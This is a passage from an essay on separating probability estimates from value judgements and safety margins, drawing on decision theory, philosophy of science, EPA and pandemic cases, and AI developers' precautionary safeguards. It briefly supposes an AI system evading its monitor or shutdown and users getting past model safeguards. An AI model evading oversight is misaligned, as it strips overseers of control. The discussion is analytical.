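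Small chances can also add up across people. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and 500,000 people can each launch a rocket that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping it. If everyone launches, the chance of success is over 99%. If everyone follows Buffon and ignores their own small chance, the asteroid hits. Seatbelts are a milder case. The chance of a fatal crash on any one journey is tiny, but people still wear them. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* argues that they do so to reduce their overall risk, so the habit doesn't show that they would make a large sacrifice for a single one-in-a-million chance.

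A cut-off can even lead people to pay to avoid a choice they could decline. Kosonen illustrates this with a closely related rule, under which people ignore outcomes they know won't happen. Someone holds a lottery ticket that pays a modest prize for five correct numbers. They could swap it for one that pays a huge prize for seven, but they consider that ticket worthless because they treat the chance of seven as zero. If the first five numbers came up, the chance of all seven would no longer be negligible, and they would want to swap. They would therefore pay today to stop themselves from later giving up the first ticket for one they now think is worthless.

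Decision theorists haven't found an alternative without drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas (2021), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory has at least one of three unattractive implications. It may recommend risking a huge gain for an arbitrarily small chance of a much larger one, or it may allow giving up a huge potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Otherwise, it must give up transitivity, the rule that anything better than a second option must also beat whatever that second option beats.

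Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* makes the more practical argument that we can ignore some tiny probabilities because our evidence is often too coarse to distinguish them from zero. That seems right for Pascal's mugger, since nobody has grounds for putting the chance that he's telling the truth at 1 in 10 quadrillion rather than 1 in 10 quintillion.

### Are estimates of AI risk that small?

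Most published estimates of AI risk are far above the proposed cut-offs:

| Estimate or cut-off | Probability |
|---|---|
| Tournament experts, extinction by 2100 | 1 in 33 |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | about 1 in 260 |
| Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, existential catastrophe by 2100 | about 1 in 830 |
| Buffon's cut-off | 1 in 10,000 |
| Condorcet's cut-off | 1 in 144,768 |
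| Members of the public asked for odds, extinction by 2100 | 1 in 30 million |
| Monton's cut-off | 1 in 2 quadrillion |

Even the sceptics' estimate is 12 times Buffon's cut-off. Only the public's answer given as odds falls below both his cut-off and Condorcet's, and a change in the question had shifted that answer by a factor of about 600,000. However, Buffon's cut-off was for the risk in a single day, and the sceptics' estimate, spread evenly until 2100, is less than 1 in 20 million a day. Someone who gives no thought to dying today may still sensibly buy life insurance, so the longer period is the better guide for policies that take years to work.

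*Pascal's mugging*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism, observes that people sometimes misuse the term for any argument about high stakes, however probable the outcome. A 3% chance of extinction, like a 3% chance of a house fire, is too high for the term to apply. It fits better when an argument multiplies a tiny chance by trillions of people who may live in the distant future. Jones's baseline doesn't involve that calculation.

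The objection is stronger if it concerns the chance that one person's effort makes a difference. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday action affects humanity's long-term future. Such chances can be very small on Kosonen's figures. She assumes that the risk of extinction from AI over the next century is 0.1% and that \$1 billion of safety spending would remove a hundredth of it. As *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* explains, this spending would lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. On the same assumptions, a \$10,000 donation would lower it by 1 in 10 billion. Buffon would ignore both chances, Condorcet would ignore only the donation's, and Monton would ignore neither.

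Kosonen thinks donors, like the people with the rockets, should consider what they can achieve together. A commenter on the summary objects that someone who cares only about results has no obvious reason to do this, since a donor can't choose what everyone else does. This objection is a problem for a donor who ignores tiny probabilities. It matters much less for a government, which can change the risk by far more than any one donor by spending billions or setting rules for a whole industry.

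## Can probability estimates be kept free of value judgements?

The advice so far has been to estimate a probability from the evidence and only then ask how bad the outcome would be. Some philosophers of science think nobody can fully do this, because scientists must consider the harm a mistake would do before reporting anything. They are largely right about reporting, but their arguments give no reason to think a catastrophe is more likely because it would be worse.

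### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient before accepting that hypothesis, but she can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

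This is the decision threshold again. If wrongly accepting a claim is w times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, she should accept it when its probability is above w/(w + 1). That threshold is 90% if w is 9 for the buckles, and 99.9% if w is 999 for the drug. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had considered the question in that form.

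Rudner claimed that even a perfect scientist has to make value judgements, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of the job. This differs from the familiar points that scientists have prejudices and choose which problems to study. His opponents could answer those by saying that prejudices are lapses and that choosing a problem comes before the science.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, concluded instead that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests show a 99% chance that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might satisfy a vet inoculating a pet monkey, but not a doctor inoculating a child. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis, she puts the child at risk, and if she rejects it, the monkey doesn't get the vaccine. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for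 people with less to lose. If she reports the 99% probability, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own threshold.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who determines that the probability is 99% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 99%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he considered the objection one of the most serious to his own view, which needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability. He also admitted that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

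Rudner's rejoinder fails as an argument about credences. A woman who sees dark clouds and becomes 60% confident of rain hasn't accepted a theory about her own confidence. If she had to accept one, she would need to be sure enough of that theory, then sure enough that she was sure enough, and so on without end. The rejoinder also doesn't establish whether caution should raise or lower her estimate. A scientist deciding whether to approve a drug can be cautious by demanding more evidence. But no single probability is the cautious one for everybody, which is why the inflated rain forecast led the farmer to leave the crops at risk.

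### Values in the evidence

The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the idea to choices scientists make long before they reach a conclusion.

Her main example is a study of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave them to rats for two years and published the results in 1978, and regulators relied heavily on the study. Pathologists re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers in 1980 and 1990, with different results. The paper industry requested the 1990 count, in which seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify the abnormalities and decided by majority vote. The new count led Maine to relax its regulation.

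Dioxins will probably look safer than they are if a pathologist classes every doubtful growth as harmless, and more dangerous than they are if the pathologist classes them all as cancer. Douglas argues that pathologists should therefore consider which error would be worse, since lax rules harm public health and needlessly strict ones burden industry. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would help if the errors then fell evenly on all the groups. In this study, however, the pathologists could recognise the rats given higher doses from other liver damage, and most of the doubtful growths were in those rats.

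Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, as better tests did for Anna and Ben. But a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly \$3 million, and with 50 rats at each dose, researchers can't tell when a dose gives cancer to one extra rat in a hundred.

Douglas accepts that values have no part in judging whether evidence supports a hypothesis, given the scientist's background assumptions. She gives values an indirect role, in deciding which errors to guard against when scientists have to make a choice that could be wrong.

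Jeffrey's remedy partly works here too. If a pathologist thinks each of ten doubtful growths has a 40% chance of being cancerous, she could report an expected count of four instead of counting none or all ten. But scientists make far too many such choices to give a probability for each. Douglas points out that officials never hear about most of them and so can't apply their own values. Any credence based on the published count also depends on the pathologists' choices.

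People who test AI models have the same problem when a model gives a half-useful answer to a question about making a pathogen. The model may fail the test if they count every such answer as dangerous help and pass if they count none. They could publish both scores to show how much the result depends on the grading. A reader who knows whether the testers graded strictly or leniently can correct for it, just as a house painter could correct for the Weather Channel's wet bias. Douglas's argument therefore applies to the evidence people receive, but it doesn't justify raising their credence just because the danger is grave.

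### Values in the wording

Even a scientist with a clear credence has to report it, and *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (Steele 2012) revives Rudner's conclusion by looking at the form that report must take. Officials often ask for a category. Suppose an adviser has to call an AI model's risk "low" if it is below 1%, "medium" from 1% to 10% and "high" above that. She thinks the risk is between 0.5% and 2%, so neither "low" nor "medium" quite fits. If she knows that the government ignores anything "low", she may choose "medium" because she thinks missing a real danger would be worse than raising a false alarm.

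Steele also strengthens Rudner's rejoinder by distinguishing private from public decisions. The adviser doesn't decide to be 60% confident of something, but she does decide what to publish, and other people bear the consequences. Still, the argument concerns what she says rather than what she believes, and she could avoid much of the difficulty by giving the range along with the category.

Betz (2013, *In defence of the value free ideal*) thinks scientists can always avoid making value judgements. If they aren't sure of an unqualified claim, they can make a weaker one by giving a range, saying only that an outcome is possible, or saying what follows from a certain assumption. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance for its report authors. It lists six levels of understanding, from a poorly understood process to one for which scientists can give a full probability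 distribution, and advises authors to say only as much as their level of understanding supports.

Douglas objected that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough means deciding that an error wouldn't matter much. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening the statement until it is as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia. Some doubt remains even then, but policymakers don't need to worry about it.

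Betz is right that such statements exist. "Nobody has ruled out that AI will cause a catastrophe" is almost certainly true, but it is little help to a minister who will act only if the risk is above 10%. An adviser who says "between 0% and 100%" can't be wrong, but she tells him nothing. If she narrows the range to 1–20%, she tells him more but is more likely to mislead him. How far she should narrow it depends partly on what he will do with the answer and how much harm an error would cause, so she is making a value judgement. Betz mentions the worry that people may ignore such hedged advice or make worse decisions with it. He says those who raise this worry have offered little detailed evidence, but agrees that the question needs more study.

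By Betz's standard, Evan Hubinger couldn't present his estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction as a scientific finding, but he could report it as his own opinion, as he did. His statement "I personally think it is more than 10%" is true if he is being honest, whatever the actual risk, and readers can decide how much weight to give his opinion.

### Do high stakes make it harder to know something?

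Some philosophers think that what a person knows depends partly on what is at stake. In *Pragmatic encroachment*, Fantl and McGrath say that there is *pragmatic encroachment* on a status such as knowledge when it depends on a person's practical circumstances as well as on how strong their position is with respect to the truth.

Kim (2017) retells their best-known example in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*. Jeremy and Matt are at a station in Boston, and both hear a man say that the train stops at Foxboro. Jeremy doesn't much care whether it does, but Matt urgently needs to get there. Jeremy seems to know that it does and can simply get on, but Matt ought to check. If knowing something entitles a person to act on it, then Matt doesn't know that the train stops there, even though he has the same evidence as Jeremy.

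This can be true even if their credences are the same. Suppose both are 95% confident that they have the right train. Either would lose 1 unit of utility by checking, while taking the wrong train would lose Jeremy 2 units and Matt 500. Jeremy's expected loss from not checking is 0.1 and Matt's is 25, so only Matt should check. The stakes affect whether 95% confidence is enough to skip checking, but they don't change the confidence itself. Kim notes that many supporters of pragmatic encroachment hold a view like this, on which stakes affect whether a given level of confidence amounts to belief but not what level of confidence the evidence justifies.

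In a more radical version, the stakes would change how strong the evidence is. Kim explains that this would undermine the distinction the debate began with, because philosophers usually define practical considerations as those that don't bear on whether a claim is true.

Critics object that pragmatic encroachment lets people gain or lose knowledge for strange reasons. On some versions, Matt could come to know that the train stops at Foxboro because checking had become more burdensome. Others deny that knowing something always entitles a person to act on it. Jessica Brown gives the example of a surgeon who knows which kidney to remove but reasonably looks at the chart again before operating. Timothy Williamson suggests that Matt may know where the train stops without knowing that he knows. Jennifer Nagel offers a psychological explanation, that people with a lot at stake think harder before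 making up their minds and end up less confident. If she is right, stakes affect credences by making people examine the evidence more carefully.

Experiments on how ordinary people use the word "know" haven't settled the dispute. The dispute matters for AI risk mainly because the word can obscure what people disagree about. A developer who says "we know this model is safe" and a critic who says "no, you don't" may both put the chance of disaster at 1% and disagree about whether 99% is sure enough.

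### Different beliefs, identical choices

An adviser's words can mix probability with value, and Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, argues that her choices can't show what she really believes. He imagines asking an expert whether it is safe to cross the road before a truck arrives. To answer yes or no, the expert has to estimate when the truck will arrive and weigh being hit against getting across. Winsberg thinks the two are nearly impossible to separate in practice, for an observer or even for the expert.

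He is right about the observer, as Anna and Carl showed by raising the same alarms for different reasons. Similarly, an official who estimates a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and a loss of 1,000 will agree about every precaution with one who estimates a 50% chance and a loss of 100, because both have an expected loss of 50.

Asking them to bet might seem to solve this, because everyone can see how much money is at stake. But a dollar may be worth more to someone in one outcome than in another, which economists call *state-dependent utility*. Suppose Farah thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will take her job this year. She has no savings, so an extra dollar would be worth three times as much to her if she lost the job. Gus thinks his own chance is 25%, but he has plenty of savings and would value the dollar equally either way. An insurer offers each of them contracts that cost \$100 if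 they keep their job and pay various amounts if they lose it. If we count a dollar as 1 when they keep the job, the expected values are:

| Payment if the job goes | Farah | Gus | Both of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$400 | +30 | +25 | accept |
| \$300 | 0 | 0 | don't mind |
| \$200 | −30 | −25 | refuse |

For the \$400 contract, Farah calculates 0.10 × 3 × 400 − 0.90 × 100, and Gus calculates 0.25 × 400 − 0.75 × 100. Farah's result is always 1.2 times his, so they will make the same choice about every contract of this kind. An insurer who assumed that a dollar is always worth the same would conclude that both of them believe 25%, which is right for Gus but 2.5 times Farah's actual estimate of 10%.

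The same adjustment works for any probability strictly between 0% and 100%. Choices depend on the probability of each outcome multiplied by the value of a dollar in it, so we can always raise one and lower the other without changing the choices. Baccelli (2017) concludes in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?* that any complete solution must draw on preferences that go beyond choices. For instance, we could ask Farah whether \$100 would matter more to her if she had lost her job or if she had kept it, and by how much. She can compare the two, but nobody can offer her a choice between losing the job and keeping it.

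Winsberg may be too pessimistic about how well people can tell their probability judgements from their value judgements. When Qin changed the cost of drought-resistant crops, people changed how readily they chose them but hardly changed how likely they thought a drought was. The poisonous apples did raise estimates by a few percentage points. People therefore seem to separate probability from value fairly well in simple tasks, though a scientist who has to make many judgements about a complicated model may find it much harder.

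He also argues that the public can't simply tell scientists which values to use. An instruction to "err on the side of safety" is little help unless it specifies how far to err, and that may differ for every choice the scientists make. This seems a good reason for scientists to report probabilities where they can, even imperfect ones, because people can then apply values they couldn't have spelled out in advance.

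### Why nobody can bet on extinction

Jeffrey compared betting odds to a mercury thermometer, which is reliable only within a certain range. Odds are a useful sign of belief when the stakes are large enough to interest people but small relative to their wealth. Human extinction is far outside that range, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. A contract that pays \$1 million if humanity dies out is therefore worthless both to someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain and to someone who thinks it is impossible.

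Proper scoring rules fail for the same reason. If forecasters can be scored only when humanity survives, they score best by reporting a 0% chance of extinction, whatever they believe.

An obvious way round this is to pay the worried person first. Suppose a sceptic gives her \$100 today, and she promises to pay back \$181 in ten years if humanity still exists. If she puts the chance of extinction by then at 10%, she expects to repay about \$163, which amounts to 5% interest a year. But if a bank lent her \$100 at 5%, she would owe only \$163 after ten years, and the bank couldn't collect after extinction either. She should therefore borrow from the bank instead, however worried she is. If she accepts the sceptic's terms, it may only be because no bank will lend to her.

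People can still bet on events that would come before extinction, such as an AI system evading shutdown, because the winners could spend the money. For extinction itself, we have to ask people what they believe and judge whether they are being honest and careful.

### How much of the separation survives?

Keeping value judgements out of credences remains a sound ideal. People can check an estimate by imagining the same evidence about an outcome that matters less. If an engineer thinks there is a 15% chance that an AI system will evade its monitor while running a power grid, she should also say 15% for the same system and monitor in a video game, unless she has reason to think it would behave differently there. If her estimate falls to 5% without such a reason, her fear of a blackout has probably raised the first number, and she should correct it.

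Reports can separate probability estimates from value judgements only to a degree, because someone has to choose the tests, classify the doubtful results and decide how much to report. A reasonable standard is whether people with different values can use the same report. They can't use one that only labels a model "high risk". Suppose instead that the testers estimate the risk at 4% if they grade doubtful answers leniently and 12% if they grade them strictly. A campaigner whose threshold for action is 2% can act on either figure. A minister whose threshold is 10% needs to find out which grading is closer to the truth, and can ask to see the doubtful answers.

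## How do organisations keep a risk estimate apart from a safety margin?

A *safety margin* is extra caution that someone adds openly to a best estimate because one kind of error does more harm than another. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 20 tonnes and builds it to carry 40 has added a margin, and anyone can look up both numbers. Organisations that assess risks often build the margin into the estimate instead, so nobody using the number can tell how much of it comes from the evidence.

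American regulators had this problem with chemicals that might cause cancer. By the early 1980s people were disputing federal decisions about saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde in home insulation, and Congress wanted to know how agencies could assess such risks more reliably. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) found that the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganising the agencies wouldn't fix. Its lead recommendation was to keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and considering what to do about them (quoted in the National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment*, 1993). *Risk assessment* means estimating how large a danger is, and *risk management* means choosing a response, which also depends on costs and values.

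Assessors have to use judgement where data are missing, for example in deciding what a tumour in a mouse implies for a person. The 1983 report suggested that agencies settle such choices in advance with a written policy, allowing exceptions where the science supports them. Otherwise individual assessors would make the choices case by case, perhaps under pressure from officials who already knew what they wanted to regulate. A written policy makes estimates more consistent and harder to manipulate, but it doesn't make them accurate. The policy at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was to favour higher risk estimates at almost every step.

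### Margins that multiply

Nichols and Zeckhauser objected to this policy in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). The EPA's new guidelines aimed for a "plausible upper bound" on cancer risk, and the officials who made the decisions usually saw only that number, not the most likely figure or the plausible lower bound, which was usually zero.

The EPA often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. It estimated the highest risk to any individual by assuming that someone spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. It counted benign tumours in animals along with malignant ones. When it converted doses from mice to people, it used surface area instead of body weight, which multiplied the estimated risk by about 13. An assessor could defend several of these choices separately, but their effects multiply.

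Here is an invented example in which an analyst estimates how often someone will use an AI model to carry out a biological attack, and doubles each input to be safe:

| Input | Best estimate | Doubled for safety |
|---|---|---|
| People who try to make a biological weapon each year | 20 | 40 |
| Share of them who turn to the model | 10% | 20% |
| Share of those who get past its safeguards | 20% | 40% |
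| Share of those who then make a working weapon | 5% | 10% |
| Share of those who release it | 10% | 20% |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.002 | 0.064 |

The best estimates imply one attack in 500 years, and the doubled inputs imply one in about 16 years, or 0.064 a year. Doubling all five inputs makes the result 32 times higher. If each input independently has a 10% chance of being as high as its doubled value, the chance that all five are that high is 1 in 100,000. The analyst never chose a 32-fold margin, and an official who takes 0.064 for a best estimate may well add another margin.

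Estimates in real assessments can differ by much more. Nichols and Zeckhauser cite an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which experts considered two possible values for each of three factors. The highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

How much an assessment overstates a risk depends on how many uncertain steps it has and how cautious the assessor is at each one. Officials therefore can't reliably compare the estimates, as they could if every one were 32 times too high. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the two are rival pesticides, a regulator may ban B, and farmers will switch to A, which causes more cancer.

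Comparing a cautious estimate with a less cautious one nearly distorted the EPA's 1985 decision to reduce lead in petrol. Critics warned that refiners might replace the lead with more benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from workers who breathed more than 1,000 times as much as the public, and it applied the results to everyone. For lead, it counted only harms that researchers had documented near current levels of exposure, and it left women out of the heart disease estimate because the data were clear only for men. Luckily, even the inflated benzene risk looked small, at less than four cases a year from service stations, and the EPA went ahead.

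Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that a government can give more weight to preventing a cancer death without pretending that cancer is more common. They are replying to people who defend high estimates on the grounds that cancer is an especially bad way to die. Similarly, a school that cares most about its weakest readers should value their progress more highly, but it has no reason to exaggerate how well their reading programme works.

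They propose that officials use the average of the possible risks, weighted by how likely each is to be correct. If scientists are 90% confident that a chemical gives cancer to 1 person in 100,000 and 10% confident that it gives cancer to 1 in 10,000, the average is 1.9 in 100,000. That is about a fifth of the upper bound and nearly twice the most likely figure.

The weights are hard to choose. For perchloroethylene, nobody could say which assumptions were best, and a weight of 1% on the highest estimate would make the average about 350 times the lowest estimate. Averaging therefore still depends on the assessor's judgement, but it expresses that judgement as a number that other people can see and dispute.

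The EPA partly changed course. According to the magazine Resources, the agency's proposed re-evaluations of individual chemicals, including arsenic and dioxin, all lowered the estimated risk, generally about tenfold, and in 1988 it decided to rewrite the guidelines. When the view that assessors had been too cautious became popular in Congress, the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency disputed it in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*. Both sides might be right about different chemicals, since an assessor can double five inputs and still miss another way the chemical does harm.

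### When a planning figure becomes a forecast

Even when an organisation labels its margin, the public may not notice. The British government's plans for a flu pandemic used a "reasonable worst case" of 750,000 deaths. Under the assumptions in the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011), up to half the population falls ill and up to 2.5% of those people die, which would mean 750,000 deaths in a population of 60 million. In a planning document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials conceded that combining these figures could be misleading, because such high rates of illness and death were unlikely to occur together. They still kept 750,000 as the planning figure.

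Swine flu reached Britain in April 2009, and ten people were known to have died by 6 July. On 16 July the government gave planners a new reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. That was about 142 times the 457 deaths known by 18 March 2010.

Hine's official review, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2010), found that England's chief medical officer had taken great care to tell journalists that the figure of 65,000 deaths was for planning and wasn't a prediction. Some reported it that way, but the public still got the impression that the government was predicting that many deaths. When the review came out, The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* said the warnings had "proved far too pessimistic".

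A milder outcome doesn't mean that the worst case was too pessimistic. But the government hadn't said how likely 65,000 deaths were, so no one could show that the figure had been reasonable either. Several people told Hine that choosing the most pessimistic value for every input made the combined scenario extremely unlikely. She thought the phrase "reasonable worst case" made the scenario sound fairly likely and advised the government to reconsider the wording, but the 2011 strategy kept it.

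In July the government had good reason not to publish a best estimate. Many infected people had no symptoms, so the modellers didn't know how many cases there were and couldn't work out what share of them died. Once they had data from the first wave, their forecasts of the second were very accurate. Hine reports that officials never used those forecasts in public because they were still concentrating on the planning figures. She recommended publishing forecasts regularly, which would also have made any single worst case less newsworthy.

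She judged the response proportionate and effective overall. It cost £1.2 billion, of which £654.75 million went on preparations before the pandemic (Williams, 2010). To check her judgement, we need a probability. Suppose the other £545 million could have prevented a tenth of 65,000 deaths, and the government valued each life at £1 million. Counting only that scenario, the spending was worthwhile if the scenario's probability was above about 8%. It therefore matters a great deal whether the government thought the probability was 20% or 0.2%, but nobody could work that out from the planning figure.

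Hine also recommended that ministers choose consciously between preparing for the worst case and preparing for the most likely outcome. Making the choice openly would be an improvement, but either option ignores how probable the different outcomes are. If there is a 90% chance of 500 deaths and a 10% chance of 65,000, the most likely outcome is 500 and the average is 6,950. A minister who knows both probabilities might order vaccine for the worse outcome under a contract that allows cancellation. The government did negotiate a break clause with one of its two vaccine suppliers, but the other refused. The lack of a second clause became expensive when one dose per person turned out to be enough.

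### Safeguards for a danger nobody has confirmed

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's policy requires these safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but "could not rule out" that it needed the safeguards.

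Opus 4 had done clearly better than the previous model on test tasks related to such weapons, and some outside testers said it behaved unlike any model they had tried. Reaching a conclusion from such tests also takes longer as a model gets close to the threshold. Anthropic also said it acted early because it wanted the safeguards ready before a model definitely needed them and expected to improve them through use.

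The safeguards included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, as well as classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous help with biological weapons. In its announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate requests. It also said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

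This is a much better separation than the EPA's. Anthropic justified the safeguards without announcing that Opus 4 was dangerous. Its policy also clearly puts the burden of proof on the company, because a model needs the stricter safeguards unless Anthropic has established that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

Critics mainly questioned whether Anthropic was keeping its promises. In 2023 it had committed to defining the next level, ASL-4, and its warning signs before reaching ASL-3. When it released Opus 4, it had published thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning signs. Anthropic answered that it had replaced the 2023 policy through a formal process the year before the release. Critics also objected that the company judges its own compliance and that no law penalises it for breaking the policy. These objections don't show that Anthropic's account of Opus 4 was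 wrong, but outsiders can't rely on a safety margin if the company can change the threshold it is measured from.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later for ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classes it as "High" in biological and chemical capability, while admitting that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The card explains that tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or more training might bring out abilities that the testers missed. Fortune (2025) quotes an employee who also couldn't say for sure that the model was dangerous, but thought that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

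The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised this in *Risky Business* as a practice for other developers to copy. A more critical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, faults OpenAI for not saying whether it had put the matching security controls in place, and for setting a standard for them that is too vague for outsiders to check. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) shows how easily a precaution can be reported as a finding. The article says the model "might" raise the risk, but the headline omits "might".

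OpenAI later used almost the same sentences about GPT-5. A reader comparing the two documents can't tell whether the company thought GPT-5 was more likely to be dangerous than ChatGPT Agent, less likely, or about as likely.

### How the companies put it in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyberattack danger in its policy. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra, now released as GPT-6 Astra, met the threshold.

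The early precaution was sensible, and OpenAI kept it separate from the later finding. But "cannot rule out" would have been true whether the company put the chance at 3% or 90%. With a number, governments and other companies could have judged how urgently to prepare. A series of such numbers would also let people check the company's calibration, because tests often settle within weeks or months whether a model has a capability.

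Anthropic now describes its judgements in a more graded way. The policy it adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of one of its earlier model reports. On 1 September, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model. In it, the company judges that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

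For cyberattacks, the company chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1, the version on general release, and says that this means blocking some harmless requests. This is an open margin in the sense used here, because the company states what the model can do and, separately, how much legitimate use the company is willing to give up.

Its statement about *alignment risk*, the danger that the model itself acts against people's intentions, is harder to interpret. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Uncertainty can legitimately raise an estimate, since even a small chance of a much higher risk raises the average. But a company could also move from "very low" to "low" as a precaution, which would build a safety margin into the estimate. Without numbers,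 readers can't tell which happened.

In explaining these decisions, the companies distinguish what they know from what they are doing as a precaution. They say much less about how likely they think the danger is, how much harm they assume, what the safeguards cost, or how much work the safeguards block. Anthropic withholds details of the attacks it worries about most to avoid encouraging anyone to try them. That is a good reason to keep the methods secret, but publishing a probability estimate wouldn't help an attacker much.

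### A format for reporting both

The threshold rule shows what a report has to contain. A precaution is worthwhile when p is above C/(rL), so readers need the probability, the loss, the cost and the share of the risk that the precaution removes. They also need to know exactly what event the probability refers to, and by when. Here is a report on an invented model, Heron, from an invented company. All the numbers are made up:

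| Entry | Invented case |
|---|---|
| Event and date | Within a year of release, someone uses Heron to shut down a hospital network for more than a day, and couldn't have done it otherwise |
| Best estimate | 2% |
| Range | 0.5% if testers grade doubtful results leniently, 6% if they grade them strictly |
| Loss assumed | \$2 billion, including deaths |
| Precaution | Block a class of requests except from vetted users; costs \$12 million and removes half the risk |
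| Threshold | \$12 million / (0.5 × \$2 billion) = 1.2% |
| Safety margin | The company acts above 0.6%, because it is risk-averse about deaths |
| Action | Adopt the precaution, since 2% is above 0.6% |

The company has been cautious without changing its 2% estimate. If it later decides to be twice as cautious, it can change the margin and keep the first three rows as they are. Similarly, changing a test's pass mark would affect the decision but not what the testers believe.

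People who disagree with the company can put in their own numbers. Someone who puts the loss at \$10 billion gets a threshold of 0.24% and would want the precaution even at the bottom of the range. Someone who thinks determined attackers would bypass the block, so that it removes only a tenth of the risk, gets a threshold of 6% and would probably spend the money on something else. They can see that they disagree about the loss or the block, and don't need to argue about the 2% estimate.

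The company can use the same report to explain why it rejected a stronger measure. Suppose delaying Heron for six months would cost \$150 million and remove 80% of the risk. Compared with the block, the delay costs \$138 million more and removes a further 30% of the original risk, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 23%. A campaigner who wants the delay has to dispute one of those numbers or explain why the loss is much greater than \$2 billion.

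The assessors should write down the first three rows, and how much of the risk each precaution would remove, before managers decide anything. A company can follow the 1983 advice without setting up a new department, but it needs a dated record that managers can't alter afterwards. The size of the loss depends partly on facts, such as how many patients the hospitals treat, and partly on values, so the managers should explain how they arrived at it.

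If the assessors have no best estimate, like the flu modellers in July 2009, they can leave that row empty and give a wide range. The threshold still shows how likely the event would have to be for the precaution to make sense. For extinction, where a sum in dollars may mean little, the company can directly state the lowest probability at which it would act.

A company could still choose the 2% to suit a decision it had already made. The format can't prevent that, but it gives an outside evaluator specific numbers to challenge. The evaluator could ask to see the doubtful test results, or test whether the block stops half the attacks by trying to get round it.
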